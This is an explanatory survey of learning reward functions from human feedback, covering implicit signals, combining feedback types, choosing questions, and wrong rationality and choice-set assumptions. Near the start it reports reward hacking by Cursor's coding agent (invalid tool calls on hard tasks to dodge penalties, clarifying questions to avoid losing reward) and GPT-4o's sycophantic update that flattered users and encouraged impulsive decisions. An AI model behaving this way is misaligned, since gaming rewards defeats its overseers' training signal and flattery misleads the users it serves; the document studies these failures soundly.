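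Wang and colleagues train one network to estimate *p* and another to estimate *q*, but the copying rate in the log gives only the product of the two. A rate of 56% fits *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8 as well as it fits *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes the method has already split the uncopied answers correctly. They tested it by simulating which answers people would copy in datasets with explicit ratings, so the results don't show whether real users follow the model.

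Programmers' reactions to suggested code are easier to record. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. But developers of such systems still have to define a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a similar system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule also counts suggestions that the user is still considering after ten seconds.

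Leaving cases out of the training data can be just as harmful. When Cursor trained its coding agent on users' responses, it at first discarded cases where the agent had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The agent then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because they never led to a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

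Abandoned chats are harder to interpret because people are often polite when they give up. Someone may thank an assistant that failed to find them a flight and then book elsewhere. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends ignoring unclear reactions and trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. It also suggests looking at later actions, since a person who gives up politely still doesn't buy anything. A returned item or a cancelled booking can reveal a problem the user couldn't see at the time, but this evidence may take weeks to arrive.

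### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, but few users who click one mean to decide how a model should talk to everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

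OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also mentions changes to the model's memory of past conversations, so the clicks may not have been the only cause of the flattery.

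The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reaction. The user trial relied partly on the same clicks used in training, so it was a poor way to find out whether those clicks were misleading. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

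The problem extends beyond one update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from a week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. There was a serious risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, most often because the assistant agreed with what the user already believed. Yet users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in the flagged conversations, so a reward model fitted to those clicks would score similar responses highly.

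### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have relied on this kind of evidence for longer. Their ranking systems typically favour posts that users are likely to click on, like or share, treating engagement as a sign of what people want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on Twitter by asking users about posts its ranking algorithm had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed.

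The algorithm showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said that such posts made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. Under the choice rule, an angry reply makes a post look valuable, although the person replying might have preferred never to see it. The finding is about political posts on one platform, so it doesn't show that engagement is a bad guide to everything people read.

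When the researchers asked users what they wanted to see and ranked posts accordingly, there was less anger and hostility, but users also risked seeing mostly posts from their own side.

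## Combining signals and choosing which to ask for

The Twitter users' clicks and survey answers conflicted, and a platform that has both needs a way to combine them. A household robot has the same problem when its owner has demonstrated one task, compared a few routes on a screen and pressed stop once. If the signals are independent given the reward function, the robot can multiply their likelihoods, as in the earlier example of a comparison followed by a stop.

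Multiplying the signals' likelihoods assumes that every signal reflects the same reward function. If clicks and survey answers reflect different things, thousands of clicks will outweigh a handful of answers. But when the assumption is reasonable, multiplying makes better use of the evidence than the common alternative of training a separate reward model on each signal and averaging their scores.

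### What averaging loses

Suppose the owner may mind mud on the rug, the robot brushing against a vase, or both. The robot gives each a 50% chance, and each carries a two-point penalty if the owner minds it. The owner first picks a route round the rug that is one metre longer than the route across. Later, the owner presses stop when the robot is about to brush against the vase, which delays the groceries and carries a one-point penalty. With β = 1, the first act raises the chance that the owner minds the mud to 73%, and the second does the same for brushing against the vase. The expected penalty for each therefore rises from 1 point to 1.46.

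| Expected penalty | Comparison only | Stop only | Average of the two models | Likelihoods multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud on the rug | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| Brushing against the vase | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.46 |

The comparison is equally likely whatever the owner thinks of the vase, so multiplying by its likelihood leaves the belief about the vase unchanged. Averaging still includes the comparison model's starting guess about the vase, which weakens the evidence from the stop. If the robot could keep off the rug by taking a 1.3-metre detour, it would take the detour under the multiplied estimate but not under the average.

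Averaging also doesn't increase confidence when independent signals agree. If two independent answers each raise the chance that the owner minds mud from 50% to 73%, together they should raise it to 88%, but averaging two models that both give 73% still gives 73%.

Averaging the scores of neural networks adds a problem of scale. Suppose a model trained on comparisons scores going round the rug one point above crossing it. Another model, trained on a few careless ratings out of ten, gives crossing a 7 and going round a 4. The average favours crossing, but it would favour going round if someone had divided the ratings by ten before training. Putting all the scores on one scale would solve this, but the average would still ignore how much evidence each model had.

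Metz and colleagues tested averaging with six kinds of simulated feedback. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The fifth, a description, gave the value of a whole group of similar situations and actions, and the sixth compared two such groups. The ten tasks included running, driving and moving an object with a robot arm. The researchers trained a separate model for each kind of feedback, using 10,000 pieces each, then tried both a plain average and one that gave more weight to the more certain models.

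In one of the two tasks reported in detail, a simulated running robot, the averaged models matched the best single signal. In the other, a two-legged walker, they did no better than a typical single signal, and sometimes worse. Early experiments suggested that a few well-chosen signals work better than all six.

Descriptions generally gave the best results of any single signal and were robust to noise. But the program that wrote them knew the true average reward of each group, which a person would find hard to supply. Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward's closeness to the true one was a poor predictor of how well a robot trained on it would perform. This makes it hard to decide which models to weight more heavily.

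### One reward network for four signals

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, multiplies likelihoods instead. It learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, each with its own likelihood formula. Computing the posterior exactly would require considering every possible reward function, so MAVRL approximates it with a neural network called the *reward encoder*. For each state and action, the encoder gives a best guess at the reward and a measure of uncertainty, which together describe a bell curve.

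All four signals train the same encoder. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a sample of data from each signal.
2. Use the encoder to get a bell curve for every step in those trajectories, and draw a random reward from each curve.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops are under those rewards.
4. Adjust the encoder to make them more probable.

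The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

$$\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[\log P(D_m \mid r)\big] \;-\; \lambda_1\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;+\; \lambda_2\, L$$

Here $D_m$ is the data from signal *m*, *q* is the encoder's current belief about the reward, and *p* is the prior. The first term is the log of the product of the likelihoods, averaged over rewards drawn from *q*. The second term penalises *q* for moving away from *p*, so the encoder stays uncertain where it has little data. The third term, *L*, uses the second network's estimates of *Q* for the demonstrations and stops. It is higher when the reward for each step is close to the *Q*-value at that step minus the discounted *Q*-value at the next. The researchers still have to tune $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

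The encoder's uncertainty shows what each signal leaves out. On a small grid, demonstrations left its uncertainty low along the demonstrated path but high across much of the rest. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes led the encoder to assign high rewards to squares that were only on the way to better ones. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings, and stops mainly showed what to avoid.

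Baur and colleagues tested the method on three small grids and three standard control problems: swinging up a two-part pendulum, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how much true reward it earned. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. Scores above 100 are possible because that policy isn't perfect. They tried averaging separate models on only four of the tasks.

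| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Separate models, averaged | All four, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with few rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | – | 97.9 |
| Pole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | – | 100.0 |
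| Spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Training on all four signals together gave the best or nearly the best result in four of the six tasks. Averaging separate models never beat the best single signal. On the grids, MAVRL did about as well as or better than a sampling method that comes closer to the exact calculation, and it took under 5 seconds per run, compared with about 155 for the sampling method.

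The main exception is the spacecraft, where adding 768 comparisons, ratings and stops to 32 demonstrations lowered the score by 22 points. The simulated people's behaviour matched the likelihood formulas, so with an exact calculation more evidence should have helped on average. The drop probably comes from the approximation or the training.

A method can score high without recovering the true reward. Baur and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward on the grids was from the true one, ignoring differences in scale and potential shaping. The reward learned from all four signals was the closest on two grids and second closest on the third. On the cliff grid, the policy scored 100, but the distance was still 0.48, where zero is a perfect match.

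The researchers made the machine's moves in the grids less reliable and trained new policies on the rewards it had already learned. Policies trained on the combined reward lost less than those trained on rewards from single signals.

### More signals or more data

In these tests, the model that combined signals also had more data than the single-signal models. On the grids, it learned from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while each single-signal model learned from only one of these sets. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test in which each model learned from 64 pieces of feedback in total, however many signals it used.

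| Grid | Best single signal | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Few rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |

With the same amount of feedback, all four signals together did no better than the best single signal on the cliff grid and worse on the other two. A good pair did much better on two of the grids. Results varied a lot between runs (standard errors were about 12 points for all four signals on the first two grids), so small differences mean little. In the control problems, the combination came close to the best single signal, including for the spacecraft, where it scored 112.4.

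The test also makes combining signals look easier than it would be in practice. For each combination, the researchers tried at least 125 settings, including different ways of dividing the feedback among signals, and kept the one whose policy scored highest. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose settings this way. The test also counts a demonstration and a comparison as one piece of feedback each, although they may take a person very different amounts of time.

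A stronger argument for combining signals is that it protects against a bad one. Baur and colleagues changed how the simulated people gave one kind of feedback but left the model as it was. For example, they made the demonstrator nearly random while the model was still built for near-perfect demonstrations. The table shows how much of its normal score the method kept, as a range across the three grids.

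| Corrupted signal | Used alone | Used with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 25–79% | 90–96% |
| Ratings | 51–72% | 100–105% |
| Stops | 22–100% | 90–105% |
| Demonstrations | 10–93% | 38–77% |
| All four at once | – | 43–56% |

The other signals made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. One likely reason is that errors in 64 nearly random comparisons tend to cancel out, while the grids had only one demonstration. The model used β = 10 for the demonstrator, which gives a step one point worse than the alternative a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Fitting even a few random steps would therefore distort the inferred reward considerably.

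The corrupted feedback still followed the assumed formulas, but with the wrong settings or added noise, so the test doesn't show what happens when people behave in ways none of the formulas describe.

### Tests with people

All the feedback in the experiments by Baur and colleagues and by Metz and colleagues came from programs, so the results can't show how well either method works with real people.

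Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a combined method with both real and simulated people. Their method converts demonstrations and corrections into comparisons, the form that preferences already take. It bends a person's demonstrated path at random into several similar paths and trains a neural network to score the original above each of them. It does the same with a corrected stretch of path, and also trains the network to score the corrected stretch above what the robot originally did.

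The method adds up the losses from all these pairs, which is the same as multiplying their Bradley–Terry probabilities. But pairs from the same demonstration aren't independent. If the method makes 50 bent copies of a demonstrated path, the demonstration counts as 50 answers, so the number of copies determines the demonstration's weight relative to a real comparison. Mehta and Losey gave the three signals equal weight. The method also assumes that the bent copies are worse than the original, although some random changes to a clumsy demonstration would improve it.

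Mehta and Losey first simulated 15 people who each used six interactions to teach a robot arm to carry a cup. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than using all six interactions for only one or two kinds of feedback. Variety may not be the only reason, because corrections alone worked better than demonstrations alone. They attribute this difference to timing, since the simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot had learned anything but gave corrections in response to its mistakes.

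Fifteen people then taught a physical robot arm to carry a cup close to the table, keep away from the person, or scoop and pour. Each person taught one of these tasks four times, once with the combined method and once with each of three others. The robot had no list of relevant features. When the task was keeping away from the person, the combined method had significantly lower regret than all three alternatives. On the other two tasks, it had significantly lower regret than every alternative except an interactive version of behaviour cloning.

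The participants thought the robot learned better with the combined method, but their answers about whether they liked giving different types of feedback didn't differ significantly between methods. The study compared different algorithms, not the same algorithm with one signal and with three, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from combining signals.

### Choosing the next question

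A robot that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on whatever feedback it happens to get. Jeon and colleagues suggest that it should ask for the kind of feedback with the highest *expected information gain*, which measures how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the reward. For a question with choice set $\mathcal{C}_i$, this is

$$I_i = \sum_{r} b(r) \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)\, \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)}{\sum_{r'} b(r')\, P(c \mid r', \mathcal{C}_i)}$$

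Here *b(r)* is the robot's current belief in the reward function *r*. The fraction divides the probability of an answer under *r* by the robot's overall probability for that answer. The result is in bits. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer gives one bit when the robot assigns equal probability to yes and no.

Suppose the robot is unsure whether the owner minds mud on the rug and gives each possibility 50%. With β = 1, it could ask four questions:

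| Question | Chance of the first answer if the owner minds mud | If the owner doesn't mind | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally long routes round the rug? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A short route or one three metres longer, both off the rug? | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Round the rug or across it, on one trip? | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| Round the rug or across it, on each of the next three trips? | 95% | 5% | 0.72 bits |

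The robot can't predict the owner's answer to the first question, but it would learn nothing from that answer because the owner has no preference. The second question is useless because the answer would be the same either way. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the owner would give confidently.

Mehta and Losey use the formula to choose comparisons. They train three reward networks on the same feedback and treat them as equally likely candidates. The robot then looks for two trajectories that the networks each rank confidently but in different orders.

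The same formula can compare different kinds of feedback. Suppose the robot is considering eight equally likely reward functions, and the owner never makes mistakes. There are four routes, and each is the best under two of the eight reward functions. A demonstration would show which route is best and leave two candidates, a gain of two bits. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it can't give more than one bit. The robot should therefore ask for a demonstration first.

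Both remaining reward functions rank the same route best, so another demonstration of the same task would not help choose between them. But they may rank two other routes differently, and asking the person to compare those routes could show which ranking is correct. It is therefore often better to ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later.

Jeon and colleagues found this pattern in simulated grids. A robot that could ask for both demonstrations and comparisons ended up with lower regret than one that could only ask for demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one that could only ask for comparisons. This fits the theorem in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* mentioned earlier.

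The experiment is weaker evidence for the formula itself. The simulated person never made mistakes, and the robot chose the question that would leave the fewest candidate reward functions, rather than calculating information gain. It judged demonstrations by how many candidates they would leave on average, but comparisons by how many they would leave in the worst case, which slightly favours demonstrations.

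The order can also change when time matters. If the owner needs a minute for a demonstration and ten seconds for a comparison, comparisons could reveal more per minute from the start. Jeon and colleagues note that such differences in time are easy to add to the formula. The result also depends on the β the robot assumes for each signal.

Another limitation of information gain is that it measures uncertainty about the reward function, including uncertainty that may not affect what the robot should do. If every detour is one metre long, the robot should take the same route whether the penalty for mud is three points or four.

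Where the robot asks matters too. In a hall without a vase, the robot can't learn whether the owner minds it brushing against one, however many questions it asks about possible routes. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain if a second environment allows comparisons between features that can't vary in the first.

Their teaching method therefore first looks for a small group of environments that together make every useful comparison possible, then for a small set of feedback that covers those comparisons. In two kinds of simulated grid, this led to zero or nearly zero regret in layouts the learner hadn't seen, while spreading the same amount of feedback evenly across environments left more regret. However, the method assumes the teacher already knows the true reward, so a robot still learning that reward couldn't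 use it directly.

### The choice of signal as evidence

When the robot decides what to ask for, the owner's choice is limited to the answers. An owner who can push the arm, press stop or give an instruction also chooses between kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues call this the *meta-choice* and propose treating it as evidence as well:

$$P(\text{type } i \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta_0 V_i(r)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_0 V_j(r)}}$$

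Here $V_i(r)$ is the average reward of the robot's behaviour after the person gives feedback of type *i*, and $\beta_0$ sets how reliably people choose the better type. The robot multiplies this probability by the usual likelihood of the particular push, stop or sentence.

For example, suppose the robot is about to drive across the rug. The owner can press stop, which loses three points because the groceries arrive late. Or the owner can push the robot to one side, so that only one wheel crosses a corner of the rug. The muddy mark it leaves loses one point if the owner minds mud a little and four if they mind it a lot. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each kind of feedback has only the outcome described here.

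With $\beta_0$ = 1, an owner who minds a little chooses stop 12% of the time, and one who minds a lot chooses it 73% of the time. Seeing the owner choose stop over a push therefore multiplies the odds that the owner minds a lot by about six. A robot that ignored the possibility of a push would miss this evidence, because it would compare stopping only with crossing the rug.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid with lava, where a person could correct the robot or turn it off. In one layout, every available correction still led through lava. A robot that took the choice of feedback into account became more certain that lava was bad when the person turned it off. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, and the person's decision not to turn the robot off suggested that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, the robot that considered the choice of feedback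 had lower regret than one that ignored it, and the advantage grew as the simulated person chose more reliably.

Inferring what a person wants from the kind of feedback they choose can also mislead the robot. When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice had high regret. A real owner might press stop because the button is close and the arm is heavy. Jeon and colleagues suggest including the person's effort in the model, but they didn't test this with people.

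In Mehta and Losey's study, two of the methods let participants correct part of the robot's movement instead of demonstrating the whole task again. Participants kept giving full demonstrations because, after the first two, the robot was still far from doing what they wanted. Their choice reflected how little the robot had learned, so a robot that treated the choice only as evidence about the goal could draw the wrong conclusion.

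## Wrong assumptions about how reliable people are and what they could have done

A robot that assumes the wrong rationality level β or the wrong choice set can draw the wrong conclusion from feedback that a person gave in good faith.

### Mistaking a slip for a preference

In the rug example with β = 0.5, an owner who doesn't mind the rug still goes round it 27% of the time, so seeing one trip round raises the robot's belief that the owner minds from 50% to only 73%. A robot that assumes β = 5 raises that belief to 99.995%, because it treats a common slip as something that happens once in 22,000 trips. Even if the robot used the correct β for every later trip, it would have to see the owner cross the rug ten times to return to 50%. A robot that assumes β = 0.05 raises its belief to only 52%, so it learns almost nothing but isn't misled much either.

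Assuming too high a β can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the rug penalty *w* is either 0 or 4.5. The owner's true value is 4.5, which makes crossing 7 points worse than going round. The owner goes round three times and then, distracted, crosses once. At β = 0.5, an owner with this reward function crosses on 3% of trips.

| β the robot assumes | Belief that *w* = 4.5 | What the robot does | Regret per trip |
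|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | Goes round | 0 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 65% | Goes round | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7% | Crosses | 7 |

At β = 5, one 7-point mistake is less probable than three 2-point mistakes, so the robot infers that the three careful trips were the mistakes.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, give the general reason. Write $\hat\beta$ for the value the robot assumes, $r^*$ for the true reward function, *c* for the option the person picked and $c^*$ for the best one available. Then

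$$P(c \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \;\le\; e^{-\hat\beta\,[\,r^*(c^*) - r^*(c)\,]}$$

When the person makes a mistake, this limit on the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as $\hat\beta$ grows. For the 7-point mistake, the limit is 3% when $\hat\beta$ is 0.5 and less than one in a quadrillion when $\hat\beta$ is 5.

The other half of their argument is that a low $\hat\beta$ does little harm when the person is in fact reliable. They state that if the person never errs, no reward function has a higher likelihood than the true one, whatever $\hat\beta$ is. This isn't quite right, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. If an owner with *w* = 2 always goes round the rug, *w* = 10 has a higher likelihood than the true value. A weaker claim holds for comparisons, which is that at any $\hat\beta$ above zero, a correct answer favours the true reward over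 every reward under which that answer would have been a mistake.

A more recent test had a similar result. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated demonstrators at four values of β, from random to optimal, and had the learner assume each of the four values in turn. Slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a β below the true value.

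In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, underestimating how reliable people are barely affected regret, but it left the inferred rewards further from the true ones. That matters to anyone who wants to understand the reward function and not just act on it.

### Measuring β

Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β separately for each kind of feedback. They give the person a known practice goal, collect feedback, and pick the β that makes that feedback most probable. For example, if the better of two routes is always worth one point more than the other and the person picks it 15 times out of 20, the estimate of β is log(15/5), or about 1.1.

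Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of β, since any value from about 0.1 to 2.1 would be compatible with that result. If the person gets all 20 right, the β that best fits the answers is infinite, and a robot that adopted it would treat every later mistake as impossible. So it makes sense to use a prior or a cap, particularly since overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

They tested this on simulated people in a grid with squares of four colours, where a goal assigned points to each colour. The robot measured β from four practice goals, with five pieces of feedback on each, then inferred a new goal from five more pieces. It did about as well as a robot given the true β. A robot with β fixed at 1 did much worse when the simulated people were less reliable than that.

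Seven people then took part in a study, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, with a marker that moved six squares a second and kept sliding if the person didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

Measuring β significantly improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest improvement came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

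The results show that β can matter with real people, but the researchers designed one signal to be hard and the other easy, a contrast that should make measuring β most useful. They also supplied every goal. To do the same in a home, a robot would have to ask its owner to pretend to want something, and the owner may be more or less careful about a pretend goal than a real one. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this procedure for simplicity and that a robot could instead estimate β and the goal together.

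### When one number isn't enough

A measured β can partly make up for errors that aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who undervalued later rewards and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a measured β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases.

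Measuring β on practice goals didn't help with optimism, where the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes, because the best-fitting value varied from one goal to another and didn't carry over to new ones. When the optimism was strong, every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally badly, so the robot couldn't pick out the true one. A good fit doesn't guarantee success either. With extreme short-sightedness, β was stable and the formula fitted well, but it fitted many different goals about equally well.

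Reliability can also vary from one answer to the next. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge how likely each chosen answer is to reflect a known bias, such as ignoring sample size. Training then uses a β close to 0 for choices judged likely to be biased and close to 1 for the rest.

Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained on this data with a fixed β gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time, at several values of β between 0.1 and 1. Models trained with a separate β for each choice were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. Changing a fixed β can't solve this problem because it mostly rescales the learned reward, and most of the labels still favour the wrong answer.

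The method depends on how well the judge detects each type of bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for every type the judge detected over 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four types where it was close to guessing. The researchers also tuned the method using questions with known right answers, but many preferences, such as whether to keep a rug clean, have no known right answer.

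A single β also doesn't fit a person who is still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality doesn't model learning. The paper adds the assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward gets closer to the true reward over time.

### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

Collecting demonstrations first and comparisons later makes sense when the person rarely errs. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulated grids, however, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when β was low, even though β was the same for both.

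Suppose there are 20 routes, and the robot knows that the owner's favourite is one of four of them. The favourite is worth two points more than each of the other 19, which are equally good. The robot can ask for a demonstration or ask the owner to compare two of the four possible favourites.

| β | Expected information from a demonstration | From a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
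| 5 | 2.00 bits | 0.50 bits |

The robot learns the favourite route from a reliable owner's demonstration, but it usually learns nothing from an unreliable owner's, because that owner usually demonstrates one of the 16 routes that couldn't have been the favourite. The comparison removes those routes from the owner's options.

The assumed β therefore affects both which question the robot asks and how it interprets the answer. In one simulation, where people were very reliable in comparisons and very unreliable in demonstrations, using the right β to choose questions mattered most, because otherwise the robot asked for too many demonstrations. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable signal and the robot overestimated β for every signal. Using the right β to interpret the answers mattered more in that case.

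### Options the person never had

Suppose a stack of boxes hides the route across the rug, and the owner doesn't know the route exists. They would go round whatever they thought of the rug, so the robot's belief that they mind should stay at 50%. If the robot assumes the owner saw both routes, it raises that belief to 73%. Slips tend to cancel out over many trips, but this error grows, and after five trips the robot is 99.3% sure that the owner minds, even with β at 0.5.

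People often seem to consider only some of their options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examined the deductibles households chose for car collision insurance. In its model, the choices make sense only if more than three in four households overlooked or ruled out some of the available deductibles.

Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of the shopper who noticed only one pack of peanuts, also tested which errors in the choice set do the most damage. In their simulations, a person always demonstrated the best path through a grid with lava from their own list of paths, but the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different list. The researchers sorted the cases by how the lists differed and by whether the best path across both lists was on the person's list. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means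 the wrong list happened to help.

| The robot's list, compared with the person's | Was the best path open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some paths missing, some extra | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some paths missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two averages cancel exactly. If the person would pick the same path from either list, swapping the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero when both orders are equally likely. But designers don't make both errors equally often. A designer who always assumes that people could have demonstrated any possible path will nearly always have a list that is too long, so the average regret need not be zero.

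The case in the last row is the dangerous one, because the person's choice can be the worst path on the robot's list. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long trips. The median regret in this row was zero, and the average is high because of a few very bad cases among the 24, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

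Those lists were random, so Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic error. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests the end of a journey. The robot treated the goal as one source of points among others and also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. When the person demonstrated a long route through lava, the robot drew badly wrong conclusions, with a regret of 0.666. One extra path on the robot's list was enough to cause this, though the example is only one case in one grid.

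Missing information can similarly mislead a robot. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a doctor may act on information missing from the patient's record, which makes a good decision look poor. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal.

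### Assuming fewer options on purpose

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of what the person could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a short one. In their example, a person uses a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but, at best, spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot thinks the person could have shown any motion, including one that spills nothing, it will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee.

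Two results have been proved for a robot that correctly assumes a person always picks the best option they have. If the robot's list of the person's options includes some they didn't have, it may rule out the true reward function and become certain of a wrong one. If the list only leaves out options they did have, the robot never rules out the true reward function, and at worst it learns nothing.

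With a finite β, a shorter list can make the robot more confident instead of more cautious. In the earlier example, leaving out the garden route raised the robot's belief that the owner minds the rug from 0.69 to 0.73. This may be why robots with short lists tended to be overconfident in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a result that seems to contradict Jonnavittula and Losey.

A robot can't just wait for people to show what else they can do, because people avoid their worse options when teaching. Suppose a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over, tilting is one point better, and β is 5. The chance that the person turns the cup over at least once in 50 demonstrations is 29%.

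Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives that should have been at least as easy for the person as the demonstration. Some add small random errors to the motion, and others approximate it with fewer joystick commands or with commands that change less. If these alternatives would spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

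Ten students tested the method on a real robot arm, using three tasks that the researchers had made impossible to demonstrate properly. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. The robot using the method inferred rewards more accurately than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and its behaviour had lower regret. It also did better than a robot that accounted only for random errors, and participants rated it higher than both. However, the proofs cover only alternatives that the person could have produced. If random changes happen to improve a clumsy demonstration, the robot's list again contains an option the person didn't have. The method also has settings that may need tuning for each environment.

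The results from Freedman and colleagues fit this advice better than they fit the advice in their own paper. When the robot's list of the person's options was too short, average regret was only 0.04. The serious losses came when the list included a better path that the person couldn't have taken. A long list is safe only if the person could have chosen the best option on it, and people using a difficult joystick often can't.

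Economists have worked on the same problem, and Crawford, Griffith and Iaria's *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* describes two main approaches, "integrating over" and "differencing out" the unknown choice sets. The first averages the likelihood over the choice sets the person might have had. If there is an even chance that the owner knew about the way across the rug, one trip round should raise the robot's belief that they mind to 58%, not 73%. The second uses a person's observed choices to find options they must have had, and compares only those. If the owner has used both the hall and the garden, the robot can learn from how often they pick each one without knowing what else they considered.

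### Counting the same option several times

Even a list with the right options can mislead if some of them are nearly the same. A robot can't list every possible path, so it usually works with a sample, and the sample may contain five versions of one route that differ by a few centimetres. With β = 0.5, this is what the robot believes after the owner goes round the rug:

| Paths in the robot's sample | Belief that the owner minds the rug |
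|---|---|
| One across, one round | 0.73 |
| One across, five nearly identical ones round | 0.59 |
| Five nearly identical ones across, one round | 0.84 |

The owner did the same thing each time. In the second row, the robot learns too little because the path it saw had many close alternatives. In the third, it learns too much because the owner seems to have turned down five separate chances to cross.

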